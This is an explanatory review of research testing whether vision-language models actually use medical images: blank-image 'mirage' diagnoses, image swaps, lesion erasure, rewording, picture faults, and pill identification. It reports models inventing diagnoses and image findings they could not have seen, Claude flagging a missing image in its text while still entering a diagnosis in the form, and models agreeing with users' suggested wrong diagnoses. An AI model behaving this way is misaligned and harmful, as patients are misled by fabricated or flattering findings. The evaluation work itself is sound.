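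Later models differ widely. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) sent a similar prompt, again with no image, to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the prompts also gave the user's age, sex and race. According to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), the models declined to diagnose in about 82% of roughly 11,700 replies and invented a diagnosis in 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined. This looks like a large improvement on Gemini 3 Pro, but Vohra had the models fill in a form that let them leave the diagnosis empty, which may have made declining easier.

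GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every kind of patient. When a 32-year-old Black man or woman asked about a chest X-ray, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of replies. Claude Opus 4.7 usually declined, but when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma 94 times out of 100. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", the model declined all 100 times. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so the models may have been repeating true statistics or a bias from their training, and Vohra's experiment can't show which. In either case, the diagnosis was not based on the patient's own skin or lungs.

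In 62 of the 94 melanoma replies, Claude wrote in its explanation that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the form. A person reading the whole reply could notice this, but hospital software that stored only the diagnosis would lose the warning.

### How much of a benchmark score survives without pictures

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six established benchmarks with the images removed. They define a mirage score as the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. On the picture questions of MedXpertQA, for example, GPT-5.1 got 877 of 2,000 right (43.9%) without images and 65.5% right with them, a mirage score of 67%. Across the six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end of the range.

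These percentages overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right with the pictures and guesses at random without them. It would still get about 50% right without the pictures, so its mirage score would be 50 ÷ 70, or 71%, even though it got no information from the wording of the questions. One of the three medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions, and the other two had five options per question.

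The paper also states that every model's score from the text alone was larger than its gain from adding the images. But by the paper's own counts, Gemini 3 Pro, the newest Google model in the study, is an exception. It got 37.9% of the MedXpertQA questions right without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained only about 17 points on the same questions, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to have used the images more.

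The researchers trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a hidden set of ReXVQA questions, it beat every leading vision-language model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

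The text-only model's score on ReXVQA is strong evidence that the benchmark is flawed, but not that the model can do a radiologist's job. It can't see the X-ray, so it would give the same answer to two patients who asked the same question about different X-rays. Unlike the radiologists, it had studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions. It had learned how ReXVQA's right and wrong options are written, which is of no use to a patient.

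Researchers often look for test questions that a model can answer without the image by telling the model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower in most categories than when they removed the image and said nothing. They suggest that a model told to guess becomes more cautious and stops using subtle patterns in the questions. They didn't look inside the model, so this is only one possible explanation, but the result shows that the usual check can miss some of these questions.

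The researchers propose a method called B-Clean for correcting benchmarks. Each model first takes the test without images and without being told that they are missing. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right, and compare the models, with images, on the rest. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 74% of MedXpertQA's picture questions and 77% of those in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. On the remaining MedXpertQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 77.8% to 52.3%.

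B-Clean probably deletes too much. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right by luck on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. The remaining questions are also the ones whose wording led all three models to wrong answers. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models included, and they don't claim that models never use images.

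### Blank pictures in two national exams

Exams written for doctors should contain fewer of the patterns found in a machine-made benchmark. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 60 questions from Italy's state medical exam that explicitly required the candidate to interpret an image. Each model received every question ten times with the real image and ten times with a blank one.

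| Model | Accuracy with real image | Accuracy with blank image | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |

Felizzi and colleagues take GPT-4o's large drop as a sign that it relied most on the images. But they also report that the drop was so large mainly because GPT-4o refused to answer when the image was blank. A refusal is what a patient would want, and it is little evidence of how well GPT-4o reads a real image. The other three models may also have used the real images and switched to the patient's history when the image was blank. A small drop shows only that the history was usually enough to get the right answer.

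The models' explanations are more worrying than their scores, because all four models sometimes described findings that a blank image could not contain. Given blank images in place of two brain MRI scans, Gemini 2.0 Flash described bright and dark areas in each and chose the wrong answer because of them. Models also sometimes answer after noticing that the image is blank. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), which also used 60 Italian exam questions, the model remarked that the image was blank on 35 of them but declined to answer only four to six.

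Pokrywka and colleagues tested nine newer models on 286 image questions from the Polish specialist exams of 2023 to 2026. They first classed 140 of the questions as depending mainly on the image, with text that gave almost no clinical information. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, got 54.3% of these right without the image and 73.6% with it. On the other 146 questions, the image raised its accuracy only from 80.8% to 84.3%.

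So GPT-5.6 Sol clearly used the images where they were needed. It also got more than half of these questions right without them, when random guessing would have got 20% right. The answer options probably helped, as they would in the CT question. On a separate set of text-only questions, the same model chose the right option 42.9% of the time when it saw the options without the question.

The Polish exam also has results from human candidates, which allow the comparison that earlier exam studies lacked. On the questions with human results, candidates scored 69.75% on text questions and 70.14% on image questions, so the two sets were about equally hard for people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.70% and 77.78%. Its particular weakness with images is therefore about

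(86.70 − 77.78) − (69.75 − 70.14) = 9.3 points.

The same calculation gives 2.8 points when the model's reasoning mode is off. Reasoning raised its score by almost 8 points on text questions but only about 1 point on image questions. Longer reasoning can therefore improve a model's knowledge without much improving its ability to read images. The model tested still scored above the average candidate on both kinds of question, while the other models in the comparison scored below that average on the image questions.

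Pokrywka and colleagues conclude that models make too little use of images, partly because every model did worse on the questions that depended on an image, even when it was supplied. But those questions may simply be harder, and they report no separate human scores that would help check this.

### Exchanging one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each chest X-ray with another patient's rather than a blank picture, because a model may handle an obviously wrong image in a way that reveals nothing about its ordinary answers. Their June 2026 audit covered eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run: five vision-language models, two text-only controls, and the simple classifier described earlier, which receives the image but not the question. The swap measures use the 1,852 of 2,548 yes-or-no questions that asked whether a finding such as pneumonia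 was present.

Each X-ray had two replacements, both from other patients. In the same-label swap, the new patient matched the original one on the finding in question, so the right answer stayed the same. In the opposite-label swap, the two patients differed on that finding, so the right answer switched between yes and no. The researchers then looked at the questions that a system had answered correctly with the original X-ray. A system that reads X-rays well should keep its answer after a same-label swap and change it after an opposite-label swap.

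Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the label was reversed. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the finding, because it also kept only 77.7% of its answers, and so changed 22.3%, when the label stayed the same. Subtracting the second kind of change from the first gives

53.6 − (100 − 77.7) = 31.3 points.

Lotfinia and colleagues report a difference of 30.9, because they calculate it only from cases that the model answered under both swaps. A perfect reader would score 100, and a system that ignores the picture would score 0.

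| System | Answers kept, same label (%) | Answers changed, opposite label (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (image only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Two text-only controls | 100 | 0 | 0 |

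The researchers sorted the systems into three categories. The first four in the table use the image. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, ignores the image and always answers yes, so it belongs with the text-only controls. Mistral-Small-4-119B is unstable. It changes some answers when the X-ray changes, but about as often when the answer should stay the same as when it should change. All eight systems fell into the same categories on 1,380 questions from a second collection of X-rays.

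Even the systems that use the image kept roughly half of their correct answers when the right answer had reversed. They may have kept some of these because they misread the new X-ray, not because they relied on the wording of the question. The classifier, which never reads the question, also kept 40% of its answers. The swap test can show that a system ignores the image entirely, as LLaVA-Med-7B did, but for the other systems it can't distinguish misreading the image from ignoring it.

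The text-only controls show how misleading plain accuracy can be. In one control, the researchers ran the vision-language model MedGemma-27B without images. Of the questions it answered, it got 55.3% right, more than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%), which both received the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, slightly above Gemma-4-26B, because it nearly always answered yes. On the questions that needed the image, Gemma-4-26B's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the control's.

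The models also responded differently when the X-rays were removed. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding, while Qwen3-VL-32B kept answering and retained 64% of its correct answers. Given a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B usually replied that it could see no chest, while Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered no to every question about a finding. Those answers are true of the cat photograph, but a patient who sent the wrong file might think they described their X-ray.

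Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the area of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 30% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, 34% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's and 18% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. Two radiologists who read covered X-rays changed only 38% and 13% of their own correct answers. An answer that stays the same when the marked area is covered may still come from the image, because disease often shows outside that area. One of the radiologists also judged only half of the marked areas in the sample to be accurate.

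In the main part of the reader study, the same two radiologists answered questions about 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without. They scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The systems that use the image were about as good as the radiologists at spotting findings that were present, but they also answered yes for 40% to 49% of the X-rays without the finding. The radiologists saw sharper images, 512 pixels across compared with 224 for the systems, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

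A second set of 80 X-rays all showed the finding, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. LLaVA-Med-7B did exactly that. The text-only control scored 84%, and the three radiologists who read the set scored 81%, 59% and 74%. Any comparison with doctors that uses only sick patients can produce the same misleading ranking.

The audit included no commercial models and used a resolution of 224 pixels, far lower than current services accept. Its questions also had one-word answers, whereas a patient usually gets several paragraphs. Swapping the image requires access only to a system's answers, so other researchers could run the same test on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

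Less controlled swaps give similar results. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) averaged results over 21 combinations of models and datasets. Accuracy was 76% with the right image, 56% with a random one and 54% with none. The models gave the same answer to the random image as to the right one 62% of the time. But on yes-or-no questions, two unrelated sets of answers would agree about half the time.

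### Erasing the disease and leaving the rest

Two patients' X-rays differ in many ways besides the finding, such as the patient's build and any tubes or wires. Removing the disease from an image and leaving everything else unchanged makes for a cleaner test. An early attempt, *DrVD-Bench* (2025), asked models to detect that a lesion had been removed from a CT scan. OpenAI's o3 succeeded 19% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%, both worse than guessing.

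*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine commercial models, most of them from the current generation. The researchers took 219 images with a lesion, including colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and brain scans, and used software to paint over the lesion with matching tissue. As a control, they painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. The models answered the same question about each version of an image, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?"

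The evidence sensitivity gap is the share of erased images on which a model denied the finding or referred the case, minus the same share for the control images. It is 0 for a model that reacts only to signs of editing and 1 for a perfect reader.

| Model | Right on images with a lesion (%) | Still reported the lesion after erasure (%) | Reported a finding on lesion-free images (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
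| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4 | 41.1 | 9.0 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 51.6 | 26.7 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6 | 52.1 | 23.3 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3 | 53.9 | 23.6 | 0.33 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8 | 58.9 | 30.9 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6 | 58.9 | 27.8 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8 | 61.6 | 27.8 | 0.27 |

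The models were almost equally accurate on images with a lesion, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed that they differed by about 20 points in how often they still reported a lesion after it was erased. Telling three of the models to be careful, raising their reasoning effort or sending sharper images did not solve the problem. They still reported at least 37% of the erased lesions under every condition.

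Gurram and colleagues ran the older test by replacing 183 of the images with plain grey. All nine models asked for a better image, and none reported a finding. In June, *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) had reported mirage rates of 57% to 75% in 14 models given blank or unrelated pictures. The newer models may be better, but Gurram's instructions also listed asking for a better image as a possible reply, which an ordinary chat doesn't do. Blank pictures and misleading real ones seem to be separate problems. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), extra training eliminated mirages on blank images but left some on real images of the right kind that belonged to a different question.

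The erasures were not perfect, which makes the models look worse than they are. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, looked at 36 of the erased ones and still saw the finding in 16. The models reported the finding 65% of the time on those 16, and may have been right to. On the 20 that the specialists accepted as clear, the models reported it 43% of the time. With so few images, the true figure could be from 32% to 56%, and more radiologists have yet to finish reading. Even 32% would be a high rate of false findings, but the result can't be read as an error rate for patients, because their images don't have disease edited out.

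The answers also varied with the wording of the question. After a polyp was erased from the image, the models said yes 27% of the time when asked about a polyp and 52% when asked about any abnormality. Some of the yes answers to the broader question may have been right, since the image could still contain another abnormality.

A patient can't tell from a single reply whether it came from the picture. According to *Mirage Probes* (2026), researchers can't either, and have to compare the reply with one given without the image. A patient could try a rough image swap by starting a new conversation and sending the same words with a normal X-ray from a teaching website, though none of these studies tested how well that works at home. If the model reports the same disease in the normal X-ray, its first answer deserves little trust. If it doesn't, it has responded to something in the patient's own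 X-ray, which may not be the disease.

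## Experiments that change the words or the picture quality

Two relatives of a patient might send a chatbot the same chest X-ray. One asks "Is there a pneumothorax?" and the other asks "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", which means the same thing. If the chatbot tells one no and the other yes, one answer is wrong, but neither person will find out unless they compare replies. Several research teams have tested for this inconsistency by keeping the picture the same and changing the words that accompany it. Others keep the question the same and make the picture worse, as an unsteady hand or bad cropping would.

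### The same question in other words

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Spain and Vietnam, and paired them with 92,856 rewordings. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5-mini removed any whose answer could differ from the original question's for some X-ray. The main measure is the flip rate, the share of rewordings that change a model's answer from yes to no or from no to yes. On the Boston X-rays, the flip rate ranged from 3.3% for a specially trained version of MedGemma-4B to 36.8% for RadFM, an older medical model.

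Some kinds of rewording changed many more answers than others. Replacing a medical term with an everyday one, such as "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged heart", changed only 6% to 8% of answers, which is reassuring for patients, who mostly use everyday terms. Asking whether the X-ray shows any sign of a finding, or whether the finding can be identified, instead of whether it is there, changed 25% to 35%. Some of those changes may be defensible, because a radiologist who sees a faint, doubtful shadow could reasonably say that there is a sign of a mass but decline to say that there is a mass.

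The project's public leaderboard, PSF-Med (2026), added newer models in August 2026. It uses only the 500 hardest questions from each hospital collection, so the rates should be lower on ordinary questions. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answer on 9.7% of rewordings, Claude Opus 5 on 9.5% with reasoning and 8.4% without, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 5.7%. The paper had reported much higher rates for two cheaper commercial models, including 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the Boston X-rays, where the leaderboard now lists 5.2%. The team has since changed which questions count and corrected errors in its scripts, so the newer figures are the ones to use.

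Even these figures overstate the effect of wording, because a model can also change its answer when nothing has changed. The leaderboard reports that when GPT-5-mini received the same Boston X-rays and questions a second time, 7.5% of its answers changed, compared with 11.2% when the questions were reworded. About two thirds of the apparent effect could therefore be random variation. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning of the question. When the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 500 of GPT-5-mini's decisions about which rewordings kept the meaning, it disagreed with 42 (8.4%), a rate about as high as the newest models' flip rates.

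Because some of the inconsistency is random, better phrasing of the question would remove only part of it. A wrong answer matters as much to a patient whether chance or wording caused it. Changing the picture had a much larger effect than changing the wording. Giving GPT-5-mini another patient's X-ray changed 42% of its answers.

A model can have a low flip rate without being reliable. LLaVA-Med-7B, which answered yes to every question in the X-ray swap experiment, would have a flip rate of zero. The leaderboard's results for the Vietnamese X-rays show a milder version of the same problem. The correct answer to all 500 questions was yes, so a model's share of yes answers is also the share of findings it detected.

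| Model | Rewordings that changed the answer (%) | Findings detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, without reasoning | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 13.5 | 32.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.2 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.7 | 35.8 |

GPT-5-mini was the most consistent model because it said no to nearly everything, and on these X-rays it was nearly always wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol contradicted itself more than three times as often but found eight times as many of the abnormalities. (These are the hardest questions, so no model's detection rate here represents its ordinary performance.)

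Sadanandan and Behzadan found a similar trade-off between two medical models from Google. On questions about whether a finding was present, the flip rate was 9.4% for MedGemma-27B and 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But MedGemma-27B also gave the same answer 85% of the time when a blank picture replaced the X-ray, compared with 66% for the smaller model. It was probably more consistent partly because it relied less on the image. A patient who rewords a question and gets the same reply may therefore be wrong to feel reassured.

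### Questions that come with an answer attached

A question like "Is there a fracture?" names a finding that the model can simply agree with. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models agree too readily, using paired questions about 6,303 scans and X-rays. In each pair, one question asked about something in the image, and the other asked about something absent, such as a different organ or an invented finding, so the correct answers were yes and no. A model earned credit only if it answered both correctly.

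GPT-4o answered 76.3% of the individual questions correctly but only 55.6% of the pairs, and GPT-4V and Gemini Pro fell by about as much. Yan and colleagues treat this drop of about 20 points as a sign of serious weakness, but most of it is arithmetic. If a model gets each question right 76.3% of the time, and its mistakes on the two questions are unrelated, it will get both right

0.763 × 0.763 = 58.2%

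of the time. GPT-4o was only about three points below that. The small open models of the time are a different matter. LLaVA-v1 got 55.8% of the single questions right, which would predict 31.2% of the pairs, and it managed 19.3%. A model that tends to say yes whatever the question would produce this pattern, because it gets the first half of each pair right and the second half wrong.

The title's claim applies to narrower categories, such as the location of a finding in the image. In those categories, a model got credit only if it answered every question about an image correctly, and the best models did no better than guessing. All of the models tested are now far out of date, but the method is still useful. A patient can roughly copy it by asking, in a separate conversation, whether the X-ray shows a disease that nobody suspects. If the model also answers yes to that question, its first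 yes is only weak evidence that the suspected disease is present.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, reordered the options in 175 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis from a New England Journal of Medicine collection. Clinicians had judged all of these questions impossible to answer without the picture. According to the paper's abstract, leading systems change their answers after trivial changes to the prompt, but with the picture present, reordering the options made little difference to accuracy. GPT-5 went from 66.3% to 70.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.4% to 70.3%, and o4-mini from 58.9% to 55.4%. With so few questions, changes of this size could easily be due to chance. The accuracy figures can't show how many individual answers changed, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out.

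Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. When the researchers exchanged all four for irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. This shows how much an exam score depends on the alternatives the examiner chose, since a skin infection is easier to recognise when the alternatives are a broken wrist and a brain tumour. A patient may supply no alternatives, by asking "What is this?", or only wrong ones, by asking "Is this eczema or ringworm?" when it is neither. The experiment did not include questions whose options were all wrong.

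The researchers also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown" and withheld the picture, so "Unknown" was the only answer a careful reader could justify. GPT-5 still picked the correct diagnosis in 42.9% of cases, up from 37.7% when "Unknown" was not on the list. Three of the other four models also scored higher, while o3 scored lower. It seems that the models mostly ignored "Unknown" and benefited from having one fewer diagnosis to rule out. Telling a chatbot that it may answer "I don't know" could therefore help less than a user would hope, at least with models from 2025.

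On about 100 questions, telling the models to think step by step lowered the accuracy of all of them except o4-mini. Gu and colleagues found that when a model misread the picture at the start, its later steps often built on the error.

### The order of the slices and the diagnoses

When a patient downloads an MRI scan of the head, the slices may run from the top down or from the neck up, depending on the software. They contain the same information either way, so the order should not change the diagnosis.

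Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, tested this on brain scans from 90 patients. Half had a glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a cancer that had spread there from elsewhere. The two can look very alike on MRI, but laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. Each patient had two kinds of scan. One, taken after injecting a contrast agent, makes the active part of the tumour stand out. The other, called T2, shows swelling better. The models could answer glioblastoma, metastasis or unsure.

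The researchers recorded each model's answer to the normal scan. They then reversed the slices, listed the two diagnoses in the opposite order, or reworded the instructions, and counted for how many patients the answer changed, including changes to or from "unsure". In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the contrast scan and the second is for the T2 scan.

| Model | Slices reversed (% changed) | Diagnoses listed in the other order (% changed) | Instructions reworded (% changed) |
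|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6 / 14.4 | 5.6 / 11.1 | 5.6 / 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1 / 21.1 | 6.7 / 11.1 | 3.3 / 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8 / 16.7 | 14.4 / 16.7 | 8.9 / 5.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9 / 48.9 | 59.1 / 67.8 | 19.3 / 27.8 |

MedGemma-27B, the only model of the four with special medical training, was by far the least stable. On T2 scans, its answer changed for about two thirds of patients when the prompt said "metastasis or glioblastoma" instead of "glioblastoma or metastasis". A patient would make the same change by asking whether a tumour "has spread from somewhere else or started in the brain" rather than the reverse. GPT-5.4 was much steadier, but reversing the slices still changed its answer for 13 of the 90 patients on T2 scans and five on contrast scans.

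These rates partly reflect how hard the task was. GPT-5.4 was right for 72.2% of patients on the contrast scans but only 52.2% on T2, and its answers changed more often on T2, where it was closer to guessing. When a model only slightly favours one diagnosis, a small change in the input can switch its answer. The researchers used the setting that makes replies most repeatable, but commercial models still vary somewhat at random, so a few of the changes might have happened anyway. Among the patients that Gemini 2.5 Pro had diagnosed correctly from T2 scans, it no longer gave the right answer for 14% when the slices were reversed.

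A patient would see little sign of this problem in any one reply. The models listed the slices on which they saw the tumour, and these lists stayed about as accurate when the diagnosis changed, so a model could point to the right part of the scan both times and still name a different cancer. GPT-5.4 also changed which side of the brain it named in up to 20.5% of T2 cases when the order of the slices was reversed, although no individual slice had been mirrored. The side is harder to check than it might seem, because radiology software usually displays the patient's left on the right of the screen.

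Patients might also send the wrong slices. When Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice that showed tumour or swelling, GPT-5.4 still named one of the two cancers for 26.7% of patients on the contrast scans, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 58.9%. A neuroradiologist who looked at 30 of these scans answered "unsure" every time. Explicitly telling GPT-5.4 to choose "unsure" when the evidence was insufficient lowered its rate only to 20%.

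### Hints in the message and writing in the picture

Most patients send some text with the picture, such as how long they have had the rash or what a friend thinks it is, and this can help a model a great deal. GPT-4.1 did better on skin photographs when it also had the referring doctor's note, especially if the note suggested a diagnosis. The accuracy of GPT-4 and other models of its time on medical images rose steadily as the accompanying text became more informative, while human readers' accuracy did not.

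But even a mild suggestion of an incorrect diagnosis made those models fail on many images they had identified correctly without any text. Someone who writes "my sister says this is just a heat rash" may therefore get agreement instead of a second opinion. The symptoms are still worth including because they are evidence, but the sister's guess is better left out of the first message. If the patient mentions it later and the model changes its answer, the guess probably caused the change.

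Text inside the picture can have the same effect. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 600 brain MRI scans in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* and found that text in an image can override what the scan shows. This can matter even when nobody intends to mislead the model, for example when a screenshot from a hospital's website includes part of the radiologist's report next to the scan. If the chatbot then agrees with the report, it may be repeating what it read rather than giving the patient an independent opinion.

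### Blurred, cropped and tilted pictures

Most benchmarks use clean pictures, but patients' pictures are often flawed, especially if they photograph a film against a window or a scan on a computer screen. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) measured how much such faults matter. They used 200 brain MRI images, 200 chest X-rays and 200 OCT images (cross-sections of the retina that opticians and eye clinics often take). Half of each set were normal. The researchers added one fault at a time: speckled noise, the effects of movement, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. They made a weak version of each, which a person could still interpret, and a strong version, which they considered unusable.

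The models were GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP, which only gives probabilities for fixed categories. All of them are old by now. Even on clean images, their average accuracy was between 60% and 65%, when guessing would have scored 50%.

Weak faults lowered accuracy on average by about 3% of its original value on MRI, 9% on OCT and 10% on X-rays. The MRI drop is only about two percentage points, too small to mean much with 200 images. Some failures were much more severe than the averages suggest. Light noise on chest X-rays reduced BiomedCLIP's accuracy from 76.0% to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

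Weak image faults made the models miss more disease on MRI and on OCT eye scans. On chest X-rays they made the models report more disease, probably because some of the faults look like the pale patches that lung disease often produces. A poor photograph of a medical image could therefore falsely reassure a sick person or frighten a healthy one, depending on the type of image.

Slightly cropping the brain scans raised the accuracy of the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.9%, a relative gain of 13.3%. The researchers think this is because cropping removed some of the black border, so the brain filled more of the picture. This fits the finding that blank space around an image can lower accuracy. For a patient, this means cropping out the desk or the edge of the monitor while keeping the whole scan in view.

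GPT-4o also became 8.9% more accurate at finding brain tumours when the brightness was uneven, which is harder to believe. It sometimes refused to diagnose, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, so it may have refused less often with the altered images. The same rule marks a model wrong when it correctly replies that a picture is too poor to read, so the accuracy figures alone are a poor guide to how safe the models were.

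### Whether the model notices a bad picture

A chatbot that can't read a blurred image could still protect the user by asking for a better one. Cheng and colleagues found that when images had strong faults, the models commented on the poor quality of only 19.4% of the MRI images, 12.8% of the OCT images and 11.5% of the X-rays on average. In the other cases, the models usually gave a verdict or declined for another reason, for example that the user should see a specialist.

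These averages make the models look worse than they should, because they include rotation. A rotated scan still contains all its information, and a person could turn it back. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet never flagged heavily rotated MRI images, but it flagged 94.5% of those with heavy noise and 82.5% of those with strong movement effects. GPT-4o flagged only 23.0% of the images with strong movement effects. The upgraded Claude of October 2024 flagged 62.9% of them, so a newer version was not always more cautious.

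The form of the question made a large difference. When the researchers restricted the October version to answering only "diseased" or "normal", it flagged 5.1% of one kind of ruined brain scan, down from 62.9%. The drop is largely due to the instruction, which didn't allow a comment on image quality. But a patient who writes "just tell me yes or no, is this normal?" gives much the same instruction and may lose the most useful part of the reply.

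Newer models may notice unusable images more often, since those in Gurram and colleagues' erasure study all asked for a better image when given a plain grey one. But a plain grey image is much easier to recognise as useless than a blurred X-ray that still looks like a chest.

In the artefact study, MedGemma sometimes described an image one way and then reached the opposite conclusion. With step-by-step prompts, it did this for 20.4% of the clean chest X-rays and 42.7% of those with weak movement effects. A careful reader could catch such a contradiction without looking at the X-ray. But the researchers did not observe it in the other models, so the lack of a contradiction is little evidence that a reply is right.

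Computer-generated faults are also simpler than real ones. A photograph of a film may be tilted, dim at one edge and partly hidden by a reflection, while this experiment added one fault at a time and did not include reflections. To get closer to ordinary conditions, Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on colour photographs of the retina from Chinese hospitals, with any defects they already had. The models looked for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. GPT-4o was the most accurate on good photographs, at 73.1%, and most of the models did worse on flawed but readable ones. MedGemma lost 41% of its accuracy on these, but it was the best at recognising unusable photographs, flagging 78% of them. A model that flags unusable photographs may still misread slightly blurred ones, which patients are more likely to send.

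## Tests on photographs of loose pills

Unlike an X-ray, a loose pill has an imprint that the person who took the photograph can usually check against what the chatbot read.

### How an imprint identifies a pill

To identify an unknown pill, a pharmacist reads the imprint on both sides, notes the shape, colour and any score line (the groove for breaking a tablet in half), and looks up the combination in a database.

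US law makes this possible by requiring nearly all tablets and capsules sold as drugs, with or without a prescription, to carry an identifying mark. The Food and Drug Administration's *Imprinting of Solid Oral Dosage Form Drug Products for Human Use* (2024) sets out the rule. Together with the pill's size, shape and colour, the mark must identify the active ingredients, the strength and the company behind it. The rule encourages letters or numbers but allows a logo alone. It exempts medicines that a pharmacist makes up for one patient, most drugs in clinical trials, and pills that are physically impossible to mark.

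Unlike the United States and Japan, China does not require pills to have printing on them, according to Tan, Huangfu and colleagues (2021) in *Comparison of RetinaNet, SSD, and YOLO v3 for real-time pill identification*. They examined 261 kinds of tablet and capsule commonly used in hospital pharmacies, and only 149 had any printing. Pharmacists have to throw away similar-looking pills that they can't identify.

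Shape and colour are a poor substitute for the imprint. *An Accurate Deep Learning–Based System for Automatic Pill Identification* (Heo, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that identifies a pill by comparing its features with a database. On 12,517 Korean pills, its first choice was right 85.65% of the time. This fell to 81.08% when the researchers left colour out of the comparison, and to zero when they left out the imprint. Their database sorts pills into 10 shapes, 16 colours and two forms (tablet or capsule), which gives at most 320 combinations, or an average of at least 39 pills per combination.

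Each company chooses its own imprint codes, so misreading a single character can lead to an unrelated drug. A bank card number includes a check digit, calculated from the other digits, that lets a computer catch most typing errors. The US rule requires nothing similar for pills.

### Twenty-five kidney medicines

*Identification of kidney-related medications using AI from self-captured pill images* (Sheikh, Dreesman and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT on 25 medicines that kidney specialists often prescribe. The team, at the Mayo Clinic, laid two identical pills side by side on a grey background, one showing the front and the other the back. They photographed each pair with an iPhone from about 15 cm away in good light. They told ChatGPT to use its web browser and asked, "What is this medication?" An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right name, strength and imprint.

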